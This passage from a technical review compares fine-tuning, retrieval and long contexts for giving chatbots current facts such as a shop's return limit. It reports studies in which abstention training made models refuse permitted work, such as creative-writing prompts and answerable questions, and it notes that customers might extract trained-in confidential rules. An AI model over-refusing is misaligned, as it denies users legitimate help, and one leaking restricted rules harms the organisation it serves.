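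GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for the cited cases, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 55.0%. Together these figures imply that only about 41% of its flags were correct. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. All the models had trouble with the subtler errors. Newer models would probably do better, but a checker without access to commercial legal databases will still lack some of the cases it needs.

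A shop has an easier task, because its checker needs only the current return terms. The checker can extract the number of days from a reply, look up whether the customer is a member, and compare the number with the limit for that customer. If the limit is 21 days and the reply gives 30, the checker can block the reply, no matter how many models agreed on it.

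## Fine-tuning on new facts: what is learned and what is lost

A model fine-tuned on the shop's return terms could answer "21 days" without looking anything up, so fine-tuning may seem more thorough than retrieval or answer checking. Experiments show that a model can learn new facts this way, but it learns them slowly and may start to give false answers to other questions it used to get right.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

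Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with short factual questions that a model had to answer from memory. To find out which facts were new to the model, they asked each question many times before fine-tuning, with different sample questions in the prompt. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

- Highly known: the model's most probable answer is right with every prompt.
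- Maybe known: the most probable answer is right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- Weakly known: the most probable answer is never right, but the right one sometimes appears when the software picks less probable words.
- Unknown: the right answer never appears.

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and fine-tuned the model on each. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its errors on questions it could previously answer rose roughly linearly with the number of unknown facts it had learned.

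Most of the harm came late in training, so stopping early avoided much of it. Stopping early suits a company that only wants its chatbot to adopt a certain tone or format, but not a shop that wants to teach the model its return limit, because the model will not yet have learned most of the new facts.

### Known facts lost as the model learns new ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with only the highly known and unknown groups. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 facts from each group, such as which country a place is in. They then measured what the model lost by testing it on other highly known facts that they had kept out of the training data.

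During the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the facts that were new to it, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

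Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on the "maybe known" group. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (weights), ended 11–12 points lower on the held-out facts than when trained only on known facts.

Training only on highly known facts had a drawback too. The small model's accuracy on weakly known facts, already only about 16%, dropped to 4–5%. Gekhman and colleagues had also found that including "maybe known" facts gave better results than training on only the best-known ones.

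Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The singleton rate does not predict such errors, because the model already learned these facts in pretraining.

### Why similar names interfere

Fine-tuning on unknown facts might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The new facts might also use up limited storage or disturb stored facts about similar things. To compare these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. They named some places by combining parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave others random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

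The model completely learned both the new facts with city-like names and those with random labels. Its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts with city-like names, but random labels never lowered it by more than 4 points. If training had mainly taught the model to answer without knowing, both kinds should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. If the model had run short of storage, a million random labels should also have caused a large drop.

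The researchers then replaced parts of the city-like names with random characters. With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for pure labels, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixed kinds, and 10.3 for the city-like names. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the names followed the same order in their similarity to those of real cities, from pure labels (least similar) to city-like names (most similar).

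Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a single matrix, W, that holds all the facts together. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a vector k_x called its key, and each answer y, such as Italy, has a vector u_y. The model gives the answer with the highest score:

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

Training on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes W. For an older subject h, the score of answer y then shifts by about

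η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. The last factor measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap.

Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1 relative to Italy's. If every key has length 1 and Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 0.7 relative to Italy's. If Italy's score for Milan was only 0.5 higher before training, the model now places Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.4, it would still place Milan in Italy.

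When a model learns many new facts, the shifts towards different countries partly cancel out. The typical size of the combined shift still grows with the square root of the number of new facts and in direct proportion to their typical overlap. Doubling the overlap therefore does as much harm as learning four times as many facts. The theory predicts which facts cause more forgetting, but not how many points of accuracy the model loses.

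Nobody has run this experiment with return terms. If the theory holds for them, a model that learns the shop's 21-day limit might become less reliable about similar subjects, such as the shop's warranty period or the return limits of other shops.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested several remedies, including one for a company that wants to teach a model a format but not new facts. The company can update only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, and freeze all other weights. The model then learns the format but almost none of the new facts in the training data.

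If the model does need to learn new facts, the researchers recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a frozen copy. They then train on all the facts while minimising

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual prediction loss. L_distill measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. λ is the weight of this penalty and is set to 1 in the paper.

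| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

LoRA is a popular, cheap fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It only slightly reduced the loss of existing knowledge, so a company that chooses LoRA to save money shouldn't assume that it protects what the model knew.

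The results also held when the researchers fine-tuned the small model on more ordinary data, 15,000 instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. It fell 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 points when only the attention layers were updated. The model trained with self-distillation followed instructions slightly better than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model with only its attention layers updated did so slightly worse.

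The paper is inconsistent about whether updating all the attention layers together prevents forgetting. According to an appendix, it does not, but the paper's results in the table above indicate that it does. A company should therefore test this remedy on its own model before relying on it.

### A rival explanation

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues that suggests models over-generalise: after a model learned a new fact, the words of the answer became more probable even in unrelated contexts. On this account, a model trained on the shop's terms might start to answer "21 days" when asked about library loans.

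Dang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on new facts makes a model attend less to the name in a question and rely more on the surrounding words. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. They further pretrained a model on the details of 2,000 of them and omitted the other 1,000. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as degree subject, concerned omitted people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people covered in the pretraining, and attention to names also fell.

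Even a few unknown facts did a lot of harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Adding known facts of that type reduced the harm. A shop could have trouble doing this, since every question about its return terms may have an answer that is new to the model.

The wording of the questions also mattered more than their meaning. After training on unknown facts, performance dropped by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. By this logic, training on "How long do I have to return a coat?" would disturb the answer to "How long do I have to return a hire car?" more than the answer to a differently worded question about refund deadlines.

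One experiment by Dang and colleagues complicates the attention account. They added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. This greatly reduced errors on a set of real-world questions, although attention to the names in those questions fell even further. They suggest that the penalty also blocked the extra attention to names that training on known facts normally produces.

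Kaplan and colleagues' results with random labels are harder to explain by over-generalisation or lost attention. The model learned to connect the labels with real countries, just as it did with the city-like names, so both accounts would predict similar harm in both cases. Dang and colleagues' data can't settle the matter, because all their invented people had ordinary-looking names that could have interfered with stored ones. But interference between names doesn't explain why the wording around a name made such a difference, so more than one mechanism may be involved.

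Dang and colleagues also propose a remedy, KnownPatch, which puts a small number of known facts at the end of training. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same facts into the rest of the data helped less. This suggests that fine-tuning had made the old facts harder to recall without erasing them. The result doesn't show that the model kept the new facts, which a shop would need to check.

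### Matching the training data to the model

A developer can also remove from the training answers any facts the model doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small base model, on 3,468 prompts with answers written by people, changing only the answers between versions. They then asked each version for biographies of 500 people and checked every claim against Wikipedia.

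| Answers used for training | Biographies declined | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, unchanged | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Human answers without claims the model finds improbable (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| The model's own answers, after fact-checking (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
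| Human answers without claims the model can't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite tests whether the model can recall a claim by sampling two answers to each of five questions about it. It keeps the claim if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the training answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

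Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model trained with it declined to write half of the biographies and made about half as many supported claims as the model trained on unchanged answers. The table implies that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. UNIT-cut improved accuracy less, but it kept almost all of the supported claims and the model hardly ever declined. It may be the better choice where a refusal would cause serious problems.

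In another test, Becker and colleagues changed only the share of known claims in the training answers. When all the claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Almost all of the gain came from raising the known share from half to all, so partly cleaning up the data may achieve little.

Each of the three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the model declined to write 214 biographies after training on known claims only and 4 after training on unknown ones. Refusals probably teach a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge only if the other training examples stay within those limits.

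These methods reduce false answers by not teaching the model new facts. Recall Rewrite would delete the 21-day limit from the shop's examples because the base model can't recall it. The shop would then have to supply the limit in the context.

### A model trained on one company's documentation

In the experiments with invented places, a fact counted as learned if the model could answer the question it had trained on. A company also needs its model to answer questions worded differently from those in training, since customers word their questions in many ways. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could use a company's material after fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about software from the AI company Lamini.

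GPT-4 compared the model's answers to test questions with reference answers. It judged 43.9% correct, 37.8% correct with added detail and 18.4% wrong. (These percentages match 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98, although the test set had 140 questions.)

The score may be too generous. The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could often repeat an answer it had seen. Its answers were also nearly twice as long as the reference answers, and GPT-4 had only those to compare with, so it could not reliably check whether the added details were true. On a harder set, made by combining pairs of questions, 24% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer was that Lamini could process audio and video, but according to the reference answer, video would probably need other tools.

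The researchers then tested what the model had learned about 39 names of functions and settings in Lamini's software. The purpose of 23 could be guessed from the name, as with "cancel_job". The other 16 had less informative names, such as "test_cache". The tests became harder, and only names that passed one went on to the next:

- Describe what the name is for: 20 of the 23 guessable names passed, but only 3 of the other 16.
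- Give the right name for a described task: 9 of the guessable names passed and none of the others.
- Choose the right name from a list of five: only 1 of the 9 passed, although random choice would be right nearly twice on average.
- Recognise that the function resembles one from another company: the last name failed.

The model seems to have guessed what the functions did from their names instead of learning it. A guessable name is like an organisation's rule that follows common practice, while "test_cache" is closer to an unusual rule, such as a 21-day return limit. As with the airline agents, a good score on conventional rules would not show that the model had learned the unusual ones.

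Porwal and colleagues chose a small model and dataset because many companies would have similar ones. But Llama-2-7B is far weaker than current models, and they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to about 1.2% of its parameters, for four epochs. They also gave no score for the model before fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning improved it. A current model with more varied training examples would probably do better.

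### Staff replies that teach a model to invent

Companies often have thousands of old replies to customers that they could use as training data, but these replies can teach a model to make things up. Wang and Ge (2026) show how this happens in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B to answer hotel reviews, using TripAdvisor reviews and hotel managers' replies to them.

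In one example, a guest complained that a motel had no reception or staff on site. The manager replied that staff were 5–10 minutes away and that the motel was full that night, with all the cheaper rooms gone. The manager knew these facts, but they weren't in the review, so a model trained to write such a reply from the review alone has to learn to state facts it doesn't have. Because managers often say that the hotel was full, the model may say so too when it answers a new review.

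To fix this, Wang and Ge used GPT-4 to extract these facts from each manager's reply and added them to the training input, so that the model could learn to take facts from the input. Three people counted the unsupported facts in replies to 40 negative reviews. They found an average of 5.825 per reply without the added facts and 0.067 with them, a reduction of about 99%.

The test inputs did not include the extra facts, so the model had mostly learned to leave out facts that were missing from its input. It would still need the booking records in its context to tell a guest whether the motel was full. The measure is also closer to faithfulness than to factuality, because the annotators mainly checked whether the review supported each fact.

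Old support emails could cause the same problem for the shop. Suppose an employee accepted a coat after 40 days because the parcel had arrived late. The employee's reply mentions the delay, but the customer's message doesn't. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to invent delays and grant exceptions. Emails from before last month would also teach it the old 30-day limit. The shop could reduce both risks by adding the order record and the terms that applied at the time to each training example.

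### Training a model to abstain

Researchers have also used fine-tuning to try to change how a model behaves when it lacks a fact. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, first checks which training questions a model can answer. It then trains the model to answer those questions and to express uncertainty about the rest. Gekhman and colleagues similarly replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" in the training data. The model then answered fewer questions but was right more often when it did answer, and longer training did not reduce that accuracy, as it had with the original answers.

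A newer method, *Abstain-R1* (2026), also teaches a small model to make its refusals useful, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then through reinforcement learning. When the model can't answer a question, it should decline to guess and either ask for clarification or name the missing information. A shop's chatbot trained this way might reply that it can't give a return limit without knowing whether the customer is a member.

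Becker and colleagues tested a model on questions that included some about invented concepts. It declined 43.9% of the unanswerable questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 66.3% with Recall Rewrite. But the share of refusals that were justified fell from 79.0% to 71.4%. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of these asked for creative writing, which needs little factual knowledge.

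*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved text and their own knowledge, found that training three models to abstain had mostly replaced answers with refusals. Trust-Align 7B answered 24.5% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.9% for the model it was based on. When it attempted an answer, it was right 57.4% of the time, slightly less often than the original model's 60.5%. These figures imply that it attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, while the original attempted about 96%. Abstain-R1's share of correct answers fell much less, from 49.1% to 44.9%. The benchmark differs from the tasks these models were trained for, so they may do better elsewhere.

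The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. The models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers when safety training came first, but not when it came second. Most companies fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, so they may be using the less favourable order.

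*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which models trained to abstain from answering in one domain did so less reliably in others, and notes that further fine-tuning can weaken abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24%. A company that takes a model trained to abstain and fine-tunes it on confident answers about its products could therefore make it more likely to invent a return limit.

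The shop can check for both problems by asking the same questions with and without its current terms in the context. A model that has learned to abstain well should answer "21 days" when it has the terms and say it doesn't know when they are missing.

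## Retrieval and fine-tuning compared on the same material

The shop could train a model on its return terms or give the model those terms each time a customer asks. Researchers have compared the two methods by giving models the same text both ways and asking the same questions.

### An early comparison

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and Orca 2, three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They collected Wikipedia articles on five subjects, including anatomy and astronomy. They fine-tuned the models through continued pretraining, which meant training them to predict the text of these articles, as in the original pretraining. For retrieval, they used a search to add up to five passages to each question. All the questions were multiple-choice.

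The models' training data probably already included much of this material. Even so, retrieval alone beat fine-tuning alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, which covered three models and five subjects, with and without sample questions in the prompt. On anatomy without sample questions, for example, Mistral scored 55.6% with neither method, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. Using both methods beat retrieval alone in only 8 of the 30 comparisons.

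A second test is closer to asking a model about an organisation's own rules, because the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Its 910 questions covered events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training text ended. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No help | Fine-tuned on the text | Fine-tuned on paraphrases too | Retrieval | Retrieval and paraphrases |
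|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning on the original text alone improved two of the models only slightly and left Llama 2 scoring below chance. The researchers then had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each passage. The more paraphrases they used, the higher all three models scored, which suggests that a model must be trained on many wordings of a new fact to learn it. Retrieval still scored 19 to 31 points higher, and combining the two methods gave lower scores than retrieval alone.

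GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage in the collection, which suited retrieval because the search had a clear target.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, also with older 7B models. They used more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, written to require several facts. Continued pretraining raised Mistral's score from 27.6% to 32.0%, retrieval raised it to 65.4%, and fine-tuning on questions and answers raised it to 81.3%.

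That last figure probably overstates what the model learned. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same passages, so the model may have been trained on questions very like those in the test. The researchers also replaced the model's text output with a component that could only pick one of the four options. A shop's customers ask questions without listing possible answers, but many ask the same few questions, and this kind of training might help with those.

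### The best case for training

If paraphrases help, a much larger and more varied set of rewritten texts might help more. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, a language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes a new text about how each pair or group of three is related there. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as in the originals.

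The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the new texts and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 39.5% |
| Training on the EntiGraph texts | 56.2% |
| Retrieval | 60.4% |
| Both | 62.6% |

Training on the EntiGraph texts produced about 80% of the gain that retrieval did, and in this experiment combining the two did better than retrieval alone. Training on the original texts lowered the score, as it had for Llama 2 in the earlier experiment. Simple paraphrases helped much less than the EntiGraph texts.

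The 80% depends on how well the model uses the text it is given. The search found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors came from the small model. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the articles and 86.1% with the right one, a gain of about 35 points compared with Llama's 21. Training would therefore have to raise a stronger model's score by more to match retrieval.

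It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no facts. The researchers explain it with a simple model of learning. A document may connect A with B in one place and B with C in another. A model trained on it learns both connections but not the one between A and C, which a rewritten text can state directly. After t rounds of rewriting, the share of all connections that the model knows is roughly

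p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share the document states and C is the further share that follows from it. The rewriting reaches some of these connections sooner than others, and μ(k) is the proportion it reaches at rate a_k. The total rises more and more slowly towards p + C.

Rewriting therefore can't supply what the original leaves out. If the shop's terms don't specify whether a coat bought under the old limit can still be returned after 30 days, more synthetic text won't settle it. The model that writes the text might invent an answer, which the shop would then train into its chatbot.

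A later method lets a model choose its own ways of studying a text. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used it to train 8B models on the source documents for two tests. The models scored 66% on part of SimpleQA, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning. On FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial reports, they scored 26%, compared with about 10%. The FinanceBench result is a warning for organisations, because return terms, like financial reports, are full of arbitrary figures.

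### Why facts in the context are easier to use

A model that has learned a fact in one order during training may be unable to recall it in the opposite order. If it has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, it may be unable to name the director when given the film's title. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and a set of fictional celebrities, including Barrington, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues. The training sentences gave some celebrities' names before their descriptions. In the test, the model had to match a description to one of four names. It was almost always right when it had all the sentences in its context. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, because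 it chose the names of other celebrities that had come after a description in training.

A likely reason is that training on a name followed by a description changes the weights so that the name makes the description more probable, but does little to make the name more probable given the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use either one to find the other.

Context had a similar but smaller advantage over fine-tuning with made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". It also did better when the model had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". But fine-tuning alone gave some correct reversals when a fact belonged to a larger body of related facts, and context helped very little when the model was given only something's category and had to infer everything else.

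Answering customers' questions often requires such inferences. Suppose the shop's terms give members 45 days to return items, and another page says that anyone with the shop's credit card is a member. A customer with the card asks how long they have to return a coat. These results suggest by analogy that a model with both pages in its context is more likely to answer "45 days" than one that learned each page separately in training.

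Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by giving a model the training texts in its context, having it write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one with the facts in its context, and sometimes better. The shop could do the same, but it would have to generate the inferences again whenever a rule changed.

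### Training a model to use retrieved text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how to read the documents a search returns. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which each training example has a question and several irrelevant documents. Some examples also include the document that answers the question. The researchers leave it out of the rest so that the model has to memorise the answer. The training answers set out the reasoning and quote the relevant sentence before giving the result.

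They tested the method on Llama 2 7B using medical questions (PubMed), general questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), and questions about how to call programs from three software libraries. The table shows three of the five tests.

| Method | PubMed | HotpotQA | Hugging Face library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 58.8% | 0.03% | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.7% | 6.4% | 61.1% |
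| Fine-tuning, then retrieval | 71.6% | 4.4% | 42.6% |
| RAFT | 73.3% | 35.3% | 74.0% |

Retrieval made the ordinary fine-tuned model worse in four of the five tests. The model had learned to answer without documents, and the extra text apparently interfered. In one example, it answered a question about a screenwriter with the title of a film. RAFT avoided this problem, but on the other two software libraries it beat fine-tuning without documents by at most 0.3 points. Retrieval alone scored very low partly because the model gave answers in the wrong format, so those scores understate how well it could read.

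RAFT's training examples without the right document are poorly suited to an organisation's rules, because they train the model to answer from memory when the search fails, and the limit it learned may be last month's. The shop could keep these examples but change the answer to "I don't have the current return terms". Nobody seems to have tested this version of RAFT on rules that change.

*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) presents PA-RAG, a successor to RAFT, and compares it with versions of RAFT that leave out the right document more or less often. A company can also fine-tune the embedding model that runs the search. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) tests training the embedding model and the language model separately, together and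 in two phases. These methods improved results about equally but needed different amounts of computing, so a company could start with the one that needs the least computing among those its data allow.

### Putting the whole rulebook in the context

Current models accept very long contexts, so an organisation may be able to supply all its rules with every question instead of searching for the relevant ones. Whether this works has depended on the model and the length of the documents.

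*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) found that retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.9%, but putting the full regulations in the prompt barely improved it. In τ³-Bench, a test on a bank's 698 documents gave a similar result in early 2026.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, found the opposite when they asked two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines. With all three manuals in the context, the models answered 73.1% correctly, compared with 65.4% when a search by meaning chose the passages. Each answer took about the same time, but the longer context cost 26 times as much, about 12 cents per question instead of half a cent. GPT-5 Pro graded the answers and marked some justified refusals as wrong, so the scores may understate the accuracy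 of both methods.

*VELD-QA* (2026) tested newer models on questions about long documents that include charts and other images, and the results varied by model. Five of the nine models scored 3.4 to 13.3 points lower when given every page than when given the three pages that a search had selected. GPT-5.5 did about equally well either way. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.8 to 4.3 points higher with the whole document, but most of this advantage disappeared beyond 100 pages. Even these three scored 2.3 to 4.8 points higher when given only the pages that contained the answer.

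Training can improve a model's use of long contexts too. *LongR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to consult evidence in its context as it reasons. The trained model beat several retrieval systems on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts.

The shop's case is easier than any of these. Its return terms might take up 2,000 tokens, compared with about 248,000 for the factory manuals. The shop could include the terms with every question, which would remove the risk that a search misses them. At the price Hamilton and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 mini, this would add about 0.15 cents per question. A company with hundreds of pages of rules would still do better to select the relevant ones first.

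### A company policy trained into the weights

Companies that keep their rules in the context pay for the policy text again with every request, so they have a financial reason to move the rules into the weights. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on artificial policies with nested conditions and replaced the text of each policy with an identifier. Their method adds paraphrases, questions and simulated cases to ordinary examples of completed tasks.

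On the most complex policies, the weaker model, Qwen2.5-32B, completed 1% of tasks with the policy text in its prompt and 85% after training, without the text. The stronger Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 47%. The researchers suggest that a strong model has less to gain from training and more existing ability to lose.

They also tested the stronger model on τ-bench, the benchmark with airline and shop policies. It solved 28.7% of tasks after training and 27.0% with the policy in its prompt. Those percentages match 33 and 31 tasks out of 115, so the difference may be only two tasks. The researchers ran each experiment once.

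Training on tasks did not teach the model to explain the rules. On questions about a policy's details, Qwen3 scored 76 out of 100 with the policy text in its prompt. After training with 1,000 task examples it scored 59, and with 30,000 it scored 13. A support chatbot mostly has to explain rules, so a company that trained one this way could get one that processes returns correctly but misstates the return limit.

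The policies in this study were artificial, like those in τ-bench. Hamilton and colleagues used real manuals but did not test fine-tuning. No published study seems to compare retrieval and fine-tuning on a real company's policies, though companies may have run their own comparisons.

### Changing the limit from 30 to 21 days

Most of these experiments used questions about facts that stayed the same. The shop has just changed its limit, so it also needs to know how well each method works when a fact changes.

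If the terms are in the context, the shop only has to replace the old page to update them, but a forgotten copy can do harm. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows that an outdated document can overturn an answer the model would get right without retrieval. Telling the model to follow its documents makes this worse, but the same instruction helps it accept an unusual limit such as 21 days.

Old terms may still apply to past purchases, so the newest page is not always the right one. *VersionRAG* (2025) addresses a related problem in law, with test questions about the text of an Act as it stood on a given date.

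If the limit is in the weights, the shop has to train the model again each time the limit changes. At EntiGraph's ratio, a 2,000-token page would become 700,000 tokens of new training text each time. The shop could train the current chatbot further, but that training would have to override the 30-day limit the chatbot has already learned. Starting again from the original model avoids this problem but repeats all the earlier training. Either way, training on new facts risks damaging the model's knowledge of other facts.

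Stating a new limit in the prompt may not be enough if the model's weights still hold the old one. Liu, Wang and colleagues told their trained models that part of a policy had changed. The trained Qwen3 then completed at most 25% of tasks, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. With a completely new policy, the trained model completed at most 8%. Training had made the model worse at following rules in its context, at least when they differed from those it had learned. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its terms and also supplies them through retrieval could therefore be worse off after a change than if it had never fine-tuned.

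Other methods may handle changes to the terms better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, add reinforcement learning in which the model sees the policy during some practice attempts. They report that the resulting model adapts better to policy updates than models trained by simpler methods. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a network that turns a document into a small set of additional weights in less than a second. A model with these weights achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text in its context. The shop could replace the added weights whenever the terms changed, but its terms are so short that it would gain little over putting them in the context.

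Withdrawing a rule is different from changing it, because no new figure replaces the old one. None of these experiments withdrew a single rule, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Suppose the shop abolishes the longer period for members and deletes the sentence about it. If a member then asks how much longer they have, a model given nothing on the subject may invent a period, because many shops do give members extra time. The shop would do better to replace the sentence with one saying that members have the same limit as everyone else. With fine-tuning, leaving the rule out of the next set of examples doesn't remove it from the weights. The shop would have to train on examples that contradict it, or start again from a model that was never trained on it.

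Retrieval and fine-tuning can both handle different rules for different customers. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on four policies at once, and it did as well on each as when they trained it on that policy alone. But something still has to give the model the right policy identifier, and a program that can do that could just as easily insert the right terms, for example by looking up the customer's membership and purchase date and supplying the one limit that applies. Leaving the choice to the model is riskier. Wang, Liu and colleagues wrote 24 rules for using software tools, some of which depended on the version or the user. With all the rules in its context, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right tool only about 60% of the time, though the task also required it to interpret images.

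Some rules are also meant only for certain people. If the shop trains its staff discount into the weights, any customer might get the chatbot to reveal it. With retrieval, the software can withhold the page about the discount from everyone except staff. This too is an inference, since none of the comparisons tested it.

A customer who disputes an answer will want to see the rule. When the terms are in the context, the shop can save them with the reply and show the exact passage and its date. The legal research tools showed that a linked source may not support the answer, but a link lets someone check. A model that answers from its weights can also produce a link, but it predicts the link as it does the rest of its text. After EntiGraph-style training, the answer is even harder to trace to the terms, because the chatbot learned from another model's account of them. Requiring the chatbot to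 quote the sentence it relies on, as RAFT trains models to do, could help, because a program can then search the current terms for those exact words and block the reply if they are missing.
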